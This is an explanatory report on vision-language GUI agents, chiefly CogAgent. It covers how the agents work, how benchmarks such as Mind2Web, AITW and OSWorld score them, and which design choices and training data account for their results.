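# CogAgent and other vision-language models as GUI agents: benchmark performance and limits

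## What is a GUI agent, and how is its success measured?

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer or phone through the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, icons, buttons and menus that a person would use. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language. The agent receives a picture of the screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes until it finishes the task or stops early. The model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text.

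Programs normally exchange data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are more exact than a mouse pointer. But many applications have no standard API, while almost everything people use has a screen. *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for the 18-billion-parameter VLM of the same name, an early agent that worked from screenshots alone. The paper adds that icons, diagrams and spatial relations are hard to put into words, and that some parts of a web page, such as a drawing canvas, have no readable code behind them.

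### One task, step by step

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on phone tasks such as "Turn on WiFi and open {app_name}", where the test software fills in the name of an app. Suppose it fills in Markor, a note-taking app. The following run is invented, using actions the benchmark allows.

The software around the model, called the harness, sends the instruction with a screenshot of the home screen, 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 tall. The model outputs a line of structured text that names an action and its target, in this case opening the Settings app. The harness turns this line into a command to the phone, waits for the display to settle and takes a new screenshot, which shows the Settings list. The model outputs a click at x = 540, y = 610, where the row for network settings is, and the harness taps that point. The next screenshot shows the network options,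 and another click leads to a page with a Wi-Fi switch that is off. The model clicks the switch. The next screenshot shows the switch on, which is the only evidence the model gets that its click worked. The model then opens Markor and, on the last screenshot, reports that the task is complete. A checking program then reads the state of the phone itself and awards half a point if Wi-Fi is on and half a point if Markor has launched.

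Every GUI agent runs some version of this observe-act loop. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, defines it formally. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which includes every file, setting and open program. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot, and produces an action $a_t$. The action moves the computer to a state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives the next observation, $o_{t+1}$. Each observation covers only part of the state. A screenshot does not show the contents of a closed folder or an email that has arrived behind another window, so the agent has to open the folder or switch windows to see them.

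The model also keeps no memory between steps. Its only record of what it has done is what the harness includes in its input. In Xie and colleagues' first experiments, the harness included the three most recent observations and actions.

### What the model does with a screenshot

A VLM's image encoder cuts an image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. The model takes in these visual tokens alongside text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. CogAgent uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for VLMs in 2023, gives 16 × 16, or 256, visual tokens. An image of 1,120 × 1,120 pixels gives 80 × 80, or 6,400.

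Hong and colleagues observed that a 224 × 224 image conveys the layout of a screen and most objects on it but does not render text clearly. For example, a letter on a 1,920 × 1,080 desktop might be 8 pixels wide and 12 high. Resizing the screen to 224 × 224 leaves the letter less than one pixel wide and about two and a half high, which is too small to read. At 1,120 × 1,120, the letter is nearly five pixels wide and keeps its full height, which is enough to read.

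Higher-resolution images require much more computation. In self-attention, the model compares each token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. Making an image five times as wide and tall produces 25 times as many image tokens and 625 times as many comparisons among them. Much of CogAgent's design aims to avoid this extra computation.

### Screenshots, page code and accessibility trees

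An agent can also work from text that describes the screen. On the web, this text is usually HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. Where there is no such code, optical character recognition (OCR) software can read the words from the image. *Android in the Wild* (AITW; Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), a large set of recorded phone tasks, includes OCR text and a label for each icon the software recognised.

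Operating systems provide another source of information, the accessibility tree, which is designed for screen readers and other assistive software. It is a structured list of the elements on the screen. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, describes the tree as containing the names of controls, the boxes they occupy and whether a user can interact with them.

Text of this sort gives exact positions and labels, so even a language model without vision can use it, but it is long. For one set of real web pages, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) reports an average of about 4,200 visual tokens per page as a screenshot and about 123,000 tokens as HTML. The raw accessibility tree of a desktop can run to millions of tokens, and Xie and colleagues had to filter it down to the tag, name, text, position and size of the elements that mattered. The text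 is also often poor or missing. Most people never use it directly, as Rawles and colleagues pointed out in the AITW paper, so its quality suffers, and some programs expose hardly any of it, whereas a screenshot is always available.

Some harnesses combine the two. In the Set-of-Marks method, the harness draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot, and the model outputs an element's number instead of its position.

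### Grounding and the action space

A GUI agent may have to work out, for example, that the Wi-Fi switch needs pressing, and also find the switch on the screen. Researchers call the second task grounding, which means turning a description of a screen element into its position. CogAgent writes the position as a box, giving the upper-left and lower-right corners on a scale from 0 to 999, so that 500 means halfway across a screen of any size. Other agents write a single point in pixels. An agent with an accessibility tree can copy the position from the tree's text, but one with only a screenshot has to infer it from the image. In a spreadsheet, an error of twenty pixels may put the click in the wrong row.

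The action space is the set of actions an agent is allowed to take. In OSWorld it covers whatever a person can do with a mouse and keyboard, including left- and right-clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and using shortcuts. The model writes its actions as Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard, so a click is `click(300, 540)` and a downward scroll is `scroll(-200)`. The model can therefore use a loop to fill in ten fields with one output. *AgentHijack* (2026) notes that OSWorld also accepts another format, but that format requires extra labels in the prompt to define each action.

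Xie and colleagues added three special actions: WAIT, DONE and FAIL. An agent uses FAIL to declare a task infeasible, which earns it the point on the 30 of their 369 tasks that cannot be completed.

Some harnesses also let agents act outside the GUI. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets an agent run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in the same virtual machine where it clicks and drags, so it can inspect files or run a script without opening a window. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model can score differently with a different harness.

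### Offline benchmarks

An offline benchmark compares the agent's next action with a recorded human action, without executing either. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known example for the web, has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. Paid annotators carried out each task while a tool saved every page they passed through. The model receives the task, one saved page and the earlier actions, and has to choose an element and an operation on it (click, type or select). A step succeeds only if both are correct.

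The step success rate is the share of single steps that the model gets right. Mind2Web averages it within each task and then across tasks, so long and short tasks count equally. A stricter measure is the share of tasks in which every step is right, which can be much lower. For example, an agent that got each step right 90% of the time, independently, would complete a seven-step task without an error less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

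AITW uses a looser rule for phones. Two taps match if they are within 14% of the screen distance of each other, or if both fall inside the same detected element after the scorer enlarges its box. Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal. A task's partial match score is the share of its actions that match, and a complete match requires every action to match.

These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they count only the recorded actions as correct. A phone user can go back with either the system's button or the app's, and a distance-based scorer marks one of these wrong. Xie and colleagues made this objection to offline testing in general. The tests can also overrate an agent, because after a wrong step it still sees the next page the human reached and never has to recover from its mistake.

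### Live benchmarks

In a live benchmark, the agent operates real software and a checker examines the outcome. The main metric is the task success rate, the share of whole tasks the agent completes correctly by any route. OSWorld runs each task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be reset to the same starting point for each run. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the result. If the task was to delete a shop's cookies from the browser, the script reads the browser's cookie data to check that they are gone. AndroidWorld similarly checks the state of an emulated phone, for example by looking for a sent text message in the phone's message database.

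On public websites, nobody outside the company can read the database to check whether an agent succeeded. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge each run from its screenshots and list of actions. It also introduced an automatic judge, a language model that lists the task's key requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the run succeeded.

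Live tests need a step budget, the largest number of steps an agent may take on one task, because a confused agent could otherwise continue indefinitely. Xie and colleagues first allowed 15 steps, and Rawles and colleagues set the AndroidWorld limit at roughly twice what a person needs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer desktop workflows, uses budgets of 150, 300 and 500. It counts each turn of the loop as one step, and some settings let a model take several actions per turn, so equal budgets do not always allow the same number of actions.

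### Binary completion and partial score

Long tasks raise the question of what to do with work that is nearly right. OSWorld 2.0 scores the final state of each task against a list of checks, 27.25 on average, and reports two figures. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every check. The partial score is the average share of checks passed per task, allowing for their weights. *RSIAgent* (2026), which reports results on the same benchmark, writes them as formulas. If task $i$ of $N$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, then

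$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

where the term in the second sum is 1 for a perfect task and 0 for any other.

A made-up task of filing a travel claim might have ten equally weighted checks: the employee number, the dates, the account code, the hotel cost, the flight cost, the total, each of the two receipts, the approver's name, and submission of the form. An agent that gets everything right except the approver scores $s = 0.9$. Under binary completion it scores 0, the same as if it had never opened the form.

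The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent passes nine of ten checks on each of ten tasks, and another passes every check on five tasks and none on the other five. The first has a partial score of 90 and a binary completion score of 0, while the second scores 50 on both. A user who wants to submit forms without reviewing them should prefer the second agent, but one who plans to check and correct every form might well choose the first.

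The older live benchmarks do not fit this division neatly. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the original OSWorld as pass/fail, but Xie and colleagues' scoring rule allows a fraction of a point for a partly achieved goal, and AndroidWorld gives half points on tasks like the Wi-Fi example. The number of tasks tested can also vary. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, testers using OSWorld-Verified, the corrected release of July 2025, may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. *RSIAgent* covers 82 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

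The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark tests only grounding. The model receives a high-resolution screenshot of professional software and a short description of a target, and must give the target's position.

| Benchmark | Device | Offline or live | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Web browser | Offline | Steps that match the recorded element and operation |
| AITW | Android phone | Offline | Actions that match the recorded ones |
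| OSWorld | Desktop computer | Live | Final state of each task |
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop computer | Live | Final state, with corrected tasks |
| AndroidWorld | Android phone (emulated) | Live | Final state of the phone |
| Online-Mind2Web | Web browser, public sites | Live | Whole tasks, judged from screenshots and actions |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Desktop screenshots | Offline | Whether the predicted point hits the target |
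| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop computer | Live | Binary completion and partial score |

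## How does CogAgent work, and what earned its scores?

Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI released CogAgent in December 2023. As far as Hong and colleagues knew, it was the first general-purpose VLM to beat language models that work from extracted screen text on GUI benchmarks. They built it by adding a high-resolution view of the screen to an existing model, CogVLM, and training the result on large amounts of text, labelled images and web pages. Much of the paper concerns the high-resolution view, but its experiments indicate that the web score came mostly from the training data.

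### The base model

*CogVLM* (2023) describes a model with four parts. An image encoder turns the image into visual tokens, and a small adapter network converts them into the form a language model uses for words. The language model, called the decoder, takes in the image and text tokens together and writes its answer one token at a time. CogAgent's decoder is Vicuna-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It has 32 layers, and each layer passes the next a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, called the hidden state.

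The remaining part is the visual expert, a set of weights used only for image tokens. In each layer, self-attention multiplies every token's hidden state by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to determine how much of each one's value to add. In most VLMs, image and text tokens share these matrices, which the language model learned from text alone. CogVLM has separate matrices for image tokens and a separate copy of the small network that follows attention in each layer. Training can then adjust how the model handles images without changing the weights for text.

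This makes the model much larger. According to Hong and colleagues' model card for a later version of CogAgent, CogVLM has 10 billion visual parameters and 7 billion language parameters. The image encoder accounts for 4.4 billion of the visual parameters, which leaves more than 5 billion for the visual expert and the adapter. Of CogAgent's 18 billion parameters, therefore, only 7 billion belong to the language model, and the rest are visual.

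### Two views of one screen

CogVLM accepts images of 224 or 490 pixels a side, too few to make out the text on a normal screen. Other teams had tried to fit in more pixels by compressing the image tokens. The 2023 model Qwen-VL cut the number of tokens by a factor of four but accepted images of only 448 × 448 pixels. Kosmos-2.5, a text-recognition model, still passed 2,048 image tokens to its decoder.

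Hong and colleagues took a different approach, based on two observations. First, a 224-pixel image already conveys the layout of a screen, so higher resolution is needed mainly for the text. Second, models built only for reading documents do well with hidden states of 1,536 numbers, compared with 4,096 or more in general VLMs, which suggests that text features fit into a smaller space. A small component that needs little computation might be enough to read small text.

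CogAgent processes two copies of each screenshot. The 224 × 224 copy goes through CogVLM's 4.4-billion-parameter encoder and enters the decoder as 256 tokens. The 1,120 × 1,120 copy goes through a separate 0.30-billion-parameter encoder, which produces 6,400 vectors, one for each patch. Every decoder layer uses these vectors through cross-attention, with queries from the decoder's own tokens and keys and values from the high-resolution patches, so the vectors are never added to the decoder's token sequence. A token that represents a blurred button in the low-resolution copy can therefore take in details of the button's label.

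In symbols, $X_{\mathrm{in}_i}$ holds the hidden states that enter the attention step of layer $i$, one row per token, and $X_{\mathrm{hi}}$ holds the 6,400 rows from the high-resolution encoder. Each layer computes

$$X_i' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{layernorm}(X_{\mathrm{in}_i})) + X_{\mathrm{in}_i} \qquad (1)$$

$$X_{\mathrm{out}_i} = \mathrm{MCA}(\mathrm{layernorm}(X_i'), X_{\mathrm{hi}}) + X_i' \qquad (2)$$

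MSA is self-attention with the visual expert, MCA is cross-attention, and layernorm rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range. In Equation 1, which CogVLM already used, the tokens exchange information and the layer adds the result to the hidden states it started with. CogAgent introduces Equation 2, in which the updated tokens query the high-resolution patches and the layer again adds the result.

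Each step adds its result to its input, so if the cross-attention contributed nothing, equation 2 would return $X_i'$ unchanged and the model would behave like plain CogVLM at 224 pixels. The team could therefore keep everything CogVLM had learned and train the new parts on top of it.

### What the design saves

Let $L_{\mathrm{lo}}$, $L_{\mathrm{hi}}$ and $L_T$ be the numbers of low-resolution image tokens, high-resolution patches and text tokens. Attention runs in $H$ parallel heads, each of which works with $d$ numbers per token, so $H \times d$ measures how wide the operation is. With the cross-attention module, the work in each layer grows as

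$$T_{\mathrm{improved}} = O\big((L_{\mathrm{lo}} + L_T)\,L_{\mathrm{hi}}\,H_{\mathrm{cross}}\,d_{\mathrm{cross}} + (L_{\mathrm{lo}} + L_T)^2\,H_{\mathrm{dec}}\,d_{\mathrm{dec}}\big) \qquad (3)$$

The term with $L_{\mathrm{hi}}$ is the cross-attention, in which every decoder token meets every high-resolution patch. The squared term is the ordinary self-attention, where decoder tokens meet each other. If the designers had fed the high-resolution patches straight into the decoder, the work would grow as

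$$T_{\mathrm{original}} = O\big((L_{\mathrm{hi}} + L_T)^2\,H_{\mathrm{dec}}\,d_{\mathrm{dec}}\big) \qquad (4)$$

Quadrupling the number of patches quadruples the cross-attention computation in equation 3, but it would increase the computation in equation 4 nearly sixteenfold, because equation 4 includes the number of patches in the squared term.

CogAgent's self-attention has 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, for a width of 4,096, and its cross-attention has 32 heads of 32 dimensions, for a width of 1,024. With a 256-token instruction, the decoder holds 512 tokens, 256 of text and 256 from the low-resolution image. In each layer, cross-attention to the 6,400 high-resolution image tokens takes 512 × 6,400 × 1,024, or about 3.4 billion, units of work, and self-attention takes 512² × 4,096, or about 1.1 billion. Without the cross-attention module, Equation 4 puts self-attention over 6,656 tokens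 at 6,656² × 4,096, or about 181 billion, which is roughly 41 times the 4.4 billion total with the module.

The paper gives a more cautious guaranteed minimum of $(6400 + L_T)/(256 + L_T)$, which comes to 13 for the same 256 text tokens. This minimum leaves out a further factor, about 3.2 in this case, that depends on the narrower width of the cross-attention. The saving shrinks as the text gets longer. With 512 text tokens the full formulas give about 26, in line with the paper's "over 25×". With 2,048 they give about 8, because self-attention among the decoder's own tokens grows with the square of their number and by then makes up more than half of the computation in CogAgent's design.

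These ratios cover attention only. The image encoders and the other parts of each layer also require computation, so the saving for the whole model is smaller. Hong and colleagues counted floating-point operations (individual multiplications and additions) and found that CogVLM's original structure needs more than ten times as many as CogAgent's at 1,120 pixels. CogAgent at that resolution uses 12.56 trillion operations, about 60% more than CogVLM at 224 pixels (7.77 trillion) but less than half as many as CogVLM at its default 490 pixels (29.14 trillion).

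### Training on text, boxes and web pages

VLMs are usually trained on captioned photographs and web pictures, which look little like a settings menu. The team therefore assembled three more sets of data.

CogAgent's developers taught it to read using 80 million synthetic images of text in varied fonts, sizes, colours and orientations, 18 million natural images with text extracted by an OCR program, and 9 million samples from academic papers that pair images of passages with their source code. They taught it grounding, or linking words to places in an image, using 40 million captioned images with a box marking each object mentioned in the caption.

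The third dataset, CCS400K, is the closest to the agent's eventual job. The team took web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and captured 400,000 page screenshots at a range of common screen sizes. A browser-automation tool recorded every visible element on each page and its bounding box, so no one had to label anything by hand. From these records the team produced 140 million question-and-answer pairs, about 350 per screenshot. The model must either write the HTML of the element in a given area of the screenshot or give the bounding box of an element from its HTML.

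CogAgent therefore spent part of its training learning the connection between HTML and pixels, although as an agent it takes screenshots as its input.

For the first 20,000 steps, the team trained only the new high-resolution module, which has 646 million parameters, or 3.5% of the model. For the next 40,000 steps, they also trained the visual expert. The training data became harder over time, moving from synthetic text, OCR and captions to academic documents, grounding data and web pages. In preliminary experiments, this order made training faster and more stable.

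The team then fine-tuned all of the model's parameters for 10,000 steps on public question-answering sets and agent data. For the agent data, more than ten annotators collected over 2,000 phone and computer screenshots. They named five buttons and three other clickable areas in each one, wrote two questions about its content, and described how to carry out one operation the screen allowed. The team also took whole recorded tasks from Mind2Web and AITW and had GPT-4 rewrite them as questions and answers.

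The prompt for rewriting the Mind2Web data gave GPT-4 the task, the steps so far and the steps the human took afterwards, and told it to pretend that it had worked out those later steps itself. GPT-4 then wrote a plan, a description of the next action, and the exact operation, and CogAgent learned to answer in the same form. In one published sample, the user asks for the cheapest room in New York on 1 December. The model writes a seven-step plan, chooses to type "New York" in the destination field, and gives the field's box as 175, 309, 455, 356. On a 1,920 × 1,080 screen, that is the area from about 336 to 874 pixels across and 334 to 384 down. Because GPT-4 had seen the later steps when it wrote the training plans, a fluent plan from CogAgent is weak evidence that the model has foreseen the later pages.

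### Mind2Web: ahead of a language model four times its size

Deng and colleagues built Mind2Web with three test sets that measure different degrees of generalisation. The cross-task set has 252 new tasks on websites that also occur in the training data. The cross-website set has 177 tasks on new websites from fields that the training data covers. The cross-domain set has 912 tasks from two fields, information and services, that the training data leaves out. The training set has only 1,009 tasks.

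Hong and colleagues fine-tuned CogAgent on the training set. For comparison they fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA2, an open language model from Meta, on cleaned-up HTML of the same pages. All figures are step success rates in per cent.

| Model | Input | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, a few examples in the prompt | HTML | 36.2 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 30.9 |
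| Flan-T5-XL | HTML | 52.0 | 38.9 | 39.6 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | HTML | 52.7 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| LLaMA2-70B | HTML | 55.8 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen-VL | Screenshot | 12.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| CogVLM | Screenshot | 37.1 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 23.9 |
| CogAgent | Screenshot | 62.3 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 58.2 |

CogAgent beats LLaMA2-70B, a model nearly four times its size, on all three sets. The paper reports relative gains of 11.6%, 4.7% and 6.6%, which are 6.5, 2.4 and 3.7 percentage points. The overall lead is 3.8 points. The printed overall scores for the language models match the average of the three sets to within rounding, but those for CogAgent and CogVLM don't match their averages of 58.6 and 28.9. The printed CogVLM score looks like a one-digit typo. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking.

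Hong and colleagues take the result as evidence of both their model's ability and the advantage of working from the visible page. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The other two models that worked from screenshots, Qwen-VL and CogVLM, scored far below every fine-tuned language model. CogAgent was built on CogVLM, so the gap of more than 25 points between them on each set comes from what the team added. The comparison with LLaMA2 is uneven because CogAgent had trained on 400,000 web pages before Mind2Web, and the paper reports no comparable extra training for LLaMA2. GPT-4's low score is weak evidence about its ability with web pages, because the model had only a few worked examples in its prompt. Deng and colleagues, who ran that test on 50 tasks per set, cautioned against comparing such results with those of fine-tuned models.

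CogAgent works from screenshots, but its Mind2Web result also depended partly on HTML. Web pages in the benchmark have 1,135 elements on average, too many for most language models to consider, so Deng and colleagues trained a small language model of 86 million parameters to read the HTML and shortlist the most likely targets for the main model to choose from. Hong and colleagues followed the same procedure, with 50 candidates for most models, including CogAgent, so most of the wrong elements had been removed before CogAgent made its choice.

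The shortlist also limits the score, because the right element was among its 50 candidates in only 88.9% of steps in the cross-task set, 85.3% in the cross-website set and 85.7% in the cross-domain set. Even a perfect model could not have scored much above these figures.

Hong and colleagues reported only step success, which is a poor guide to how often CogAgent would finish a task. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, Flan-T5-XL got 52.0% of steps right in the cross-task set but completed only 5.2% of the tasks without an error. CogAgent's 58.2%, like every offline score, measures how often a model picks the right next action when the earlier steps come from someone else's correct run.

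### AITW: a lead that rests on one-step tasks

The strongest competitor on phones was Auto-UI, an earlier agent that also worked from screenshots. Scores on AITW are the percentage of actions that match the recorded human action, and the overall score is the unweighted average of five subsets. Google apps make up 625,542 of the 715,142 recorded tasks, so the team kept only a tenth of that subset to stop it from outweighing the others.

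| AITW subset | Typical task | Auto-UI | CogAgent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleApps | Use Gmail, Photos or Settings | 71.37 | 74.95 | +3.58 |
| Install | Install an app or log in to it | 76.89 | 78.86 | +1.97 |
| WebShopping | Find an item and add it to the cart | 70.26 | 71.73 | +1.47 |
| General | Miscellaneous apps, websites and questions | 68.24 | 65.38 | −2.86 |
| Single | One short step, mostly from shopping tasks | 84.58 | 93.49 | +8.91 |
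| Overall | | 74.27 | 76.88 | +2.61 |

About two thirds of the overall lead comes from the Single subset, where the instruction describes one short step such as closing a pop-up. Without it, CogAgent would lead by about one point, 72.7 to 71.7. On General, which holds the most varied requests, it falls behind Auto-UI. *CoCo-Agent* (2024), a paper on a rival smartphone agent, describes General as the most difficult subset of AITW. It also notes that Auto-UI condenses each screenshot into a single vector, whereas CogAgent uses 256 low-resolution tokens and 6,400 high-resolution patches. Auto-UI's higher score on General suggests that these tasks did not mainly require a more detailed view of the screen. Hong and colleagues do not discuss the loss.

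Language models scored far below CogAgent on AITW, at least partly because they were poorly matched to the output it required. LLaMA2-7B scored 28.40 and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 7.72, both working from the OCR text and icon labels that come with the dataset. An agent can score much higher with this kind of text. Rawles and colleagues had already trained a model from scratch on the same text and labels, and it matched 73.1% of the recorded actions on their standard test split. That is within a few points of CogAgent, though the comparison is loose because Hong and colleagues may have used a different test split. The language model that Rawles and colleagues tried could tap only on detected elements, and a third of the test tasks included a tap somewhere else, so it could not perform those steps.

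### Were the errors errors?

Hong and colleagues then checked by hand a sample of hundreds of actions that had counted as wrong because they differed from the recorded ones. They judged 42% of these to be correct alternatives.

The CogAgent paper gives examples of reasonable actions that differ from the recorded ones. Many phones have both a Google app and a Google search bar on the home screen, and a search can start from either. A person reading the news may scroll through the whole page before choosing an article, while CogAgent picks a relevant one that is already visible. Some recorded tasks also contain unnecessary steps, which a model that goes straight to the goal skips.

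CogAgent missed about 23% of the recorded actions. If 42% of all those misses were acceptable, it chose a sensible action about 87% of the time, rather than 77%. But CogAgent's developers judged the misses themselves, and they did not report the same check for Auto-UI. If the same share of Auto-UI's misses were acceptable, its score would rise by slightly more than CogAgent's, and CogAgent's lead would shrink. The finding shows that AITW understates what agents can do, but not which of the two agents is better.

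The matching rule can also be too generous. On a phone screen 2,400 pixels tall, its 14% tolerance for taps allows a vertical error of up to 336 pixels, which in many lists is enough to reach a neighbouring row. Rawles and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgement for one of their agents, on a small sample of Google-app tasks. A smaller share of tasks matched fully than people judged correct, so the rule was, on balance, too strict in that sample. Hong and colleagues concluded that later work should run agents in a virtual environment and check whether the task was complete, as live benchmarks do.

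### Which part of CogAgent earned the scores?

CogAgent differs from CogVLM in its high-resolution module and its training data. To measure the effect of each, Hong and colleagues trained partial versions of the model in an ablation study. These runs were shorter than the main experiment, and the Mind2Web shortlist had 10 candidates instead of 50, so the scores are lower than the main results. The table below shows the results for Mind2Web and DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents.

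| Image input (pixels) | Pre-training data | DocVQA | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | Captions and OCR | 28.6 | 34.6 |
| 490 | Captions | 57.6 | 38.6 |
| 490 | Captions and OCR | 59.8 | 40.7 |
| 224, plus module at 756 | Captions and OCR | 62.3 | 40.7 |
| 224, plus module at 1,120 | Captions and OCR | 74.1 | 41.4 |
| 224, plus module at 1,120 | Captions, OCR, grounding and GUI data | 76.4 | 54.2 |

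Training on grounding and GUI data produced most of CogAgent's improvement over CogVLM on web tasks, while higher-resolution input produced most of its improvement in reading documents. On Mind2Web, replacing CogVLM's 490-pixel input with the 1,120-pixel module raised step success by 0.7 points to 41.4, and adding the data raised it another 12.8 points to 54.2. On DocVQA, the module added 14.3 points and the data added 2.3.

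The paper gives two DocVQA scores for the 490-pixel model described as trained on captions and OCR, 57.6 in the architecture experiments and 59.8 in the data experiments. Its Mind2Web score is 40.7 in both. The captions-only model also scores 57.6 on DocVQA, and the scores on two other reading tests match too, so the team probably copied the wrong row into the architecture results. If 57.6 were correct, the module's gain on DocVQA would be 16.5 points instead of 14.3. The 224-pixel row is also from the architecture results and may have the same error. This does not affect the Mind2Web comparison.

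Resolution may still matter for GUI agents. Going from 224 to 490 pixels added about 6 points on Mind2Web, so a model does need to see the page reasonably well. The test also requires less fine vision than real use, because the HTML reader has already cut the page down to ten candidates, while an agent in use may have to find one small icon among hundreds of elements. Most importantly, the team never trained a 490-pixel model on the GUI data. The 12.8-point gain therefore comes from the data combined with the 1,120-pixel module, and web-page training may help only when the model can read the labels. Training a 490-pixel model on all the data would have settled the question. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the grounding data from that of the GUI data, since both were added together.

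The module certainly saved computation. With a 756-pixel input, it matched the 490-pixel model on Mind2Web using about a third of the operations and a little over half the training time per step. At 1,120 pixels, it scored slightly higher with 43% of the operations. These results support Hong and colleagues' description of the module as a way to get high resolution within a limited computing budget.

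The benefits of higher resolution are clearer outside GUI tasks. In the main experiment, CogAgent scored 81.6 on DocVQA, compared with 65.4 for the best earlier general model, and it had the highest score of any general model on five of six tests of reading text in images. It also beat CogVLM on the two of those six tests for which CogVLM had reported results, by 8 points on one and less than 1 on the other.

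### What CogAgent could not do

The paper ends by noting two weaknesses in CogAgent, which gave imprecise coordinates and could process only one image at a time. The appendix sorts its failures into four kinds: choosing the wrong action, giving the wrong position, misreading the screen, and hallucination (describing something that is not there). It does not report how common each kind was.

The output format probably does not explain the imprecision, because a scale from 0 to 999 divides a 1,920-pixel-wide screen into steps of about two pixels, smaller than any button. The input is coarser. Once the screenshot is shrunk to 1,120 × 1,120, each 14-pixel patch covers an area of the original screen 24 pixels wide and 13.5 high, so a toolbar icon may occupy only one or two patches.

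CogAgent accepts only one image at a time, which limits it on multi-step tasks. It receives the current screen and a written list of its earlier actions, but none of the earlier screens. It therefore cannot compare screenshots from before and after a click to detect that the click had no effect. It also cannot look back at a price or confirmation code from an earlier page unless the list of actions includes it.

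### CogAgent-9B, the December 2024 successor

A year later the same group released CogAgent-9B-20241220, which dropped most of the original architecture. The new model is built on GLM-4V-9B, a VLM that handles Chinese and English. *CogVLM2* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this base model. One encoder with 4 billion parameters processes the whole 1,120 × 1,120 image. A convolution then merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patches into one, which reduces 6,400 patches to 1,600 tokens. These enter the decoder alongside the text like ordinary tokens, so the model has no cross-attention module, visual expert or separate low-resolution copy of the image.

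The CogAgent paper had set out to avoid something close to this kind of compression, but the group later found in *CogVLM2* that 2 × 2 merging caused almost no noticeable loss of performance. The newer design needs more computation than CogAgent's. If the decoder's attention is as wide as CogAgent's, equation 4 with 1,600 image tokens and 256 text tokens gives about 14 billion units of work per layer, roughly three times as much as the cross-attention design and one thirteenth as much as using all 6,400 tokens. The large encoder also has to process the full-resolution image, which CogAgent did with an encoder of 0.30 billion parameters. The group kept the large encoder because they found it critical for recognising Chinese characters.

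Without a visual expert, the language model's own weights have to learn images too. The group mixed ordinary text into the image training to preserve the model's language ability. Hong and colleagues report in the CogVLM2 paper that the two kinds of learning competed and that language performance fell slightly. Dropping the visual expert made the model smaller, with 13.9 billion parameters in the published file against CogAgent's 18 billion. The "9B" in its name refers only to the language model.

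In the model card, Hong and colleagues claim better perception of GUIs, more accurate prediction, a more complete set of actions and better generalisation to new tasks. They attribute these gains to data collection, multi-stage training and improvements in strategy, but give no separate figures for any of them. Zhipu AI had already used the model in GLM-PC, its product for operating a computer.

According to a copy of the project's instructions on the software index ecosyste.ms, the model supports Windows, macOS and Android, and the harness must specify which one it is running on. Users can choose whether answers include a plan or a description of the current state of the screen. On request, the model also labels each action as sensitive or ordinary, which a harness could use to stop and ask the user before a payment or a deletion. The task history is still text, a list of earlier operations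 that each have a box and a one-sentence description, so the model still cannot look back at earlier screens.

The same document summarises a comparison in which the developers report that the model leads on ScreenSpot, a grounding test, on a test of single steps, and on their own Chinese benchmark. On OSWorld it was slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model with computer-use training, and behind systems that paired GPT-4o with a separate grounding model. The successor differs from CogAgent in its base model, training data and action space, and the model card includes no ablation study, so it is unclear how much the change of architecture improved the results. The results do show that a GUI agent could do without CogAgent's high-resolution module once processing 1,600 image tokens had become practical.

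## How often do agents finish whole tasks on desktops, phones and the web?

CogAgent chose the right next step 58.2% of the time on Mind2Web, where finishing a task takes 7.3 steps on average. When OSWorld, the best-known live benchmark for desktops, appeared in April 2024, the best agent finished 12% of its tasks and CogAgent about 1%. By August 2026, a single model working from screenshots had reached 86% on a corrected version of the same tasks.

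### From right steps to finished tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and success on one step tells nothing about success on the next, it completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $p^n$. For CogAgent on a seven-step task this gives

$$0.582^7 \approx 0.023$$

or about 2%. Small gains in step success therefore matter a great deal. To finish seven-step tasks half the time, an agent needs to get 90.6% of its steps right. For twenty-step tasks it needs 96.6%.

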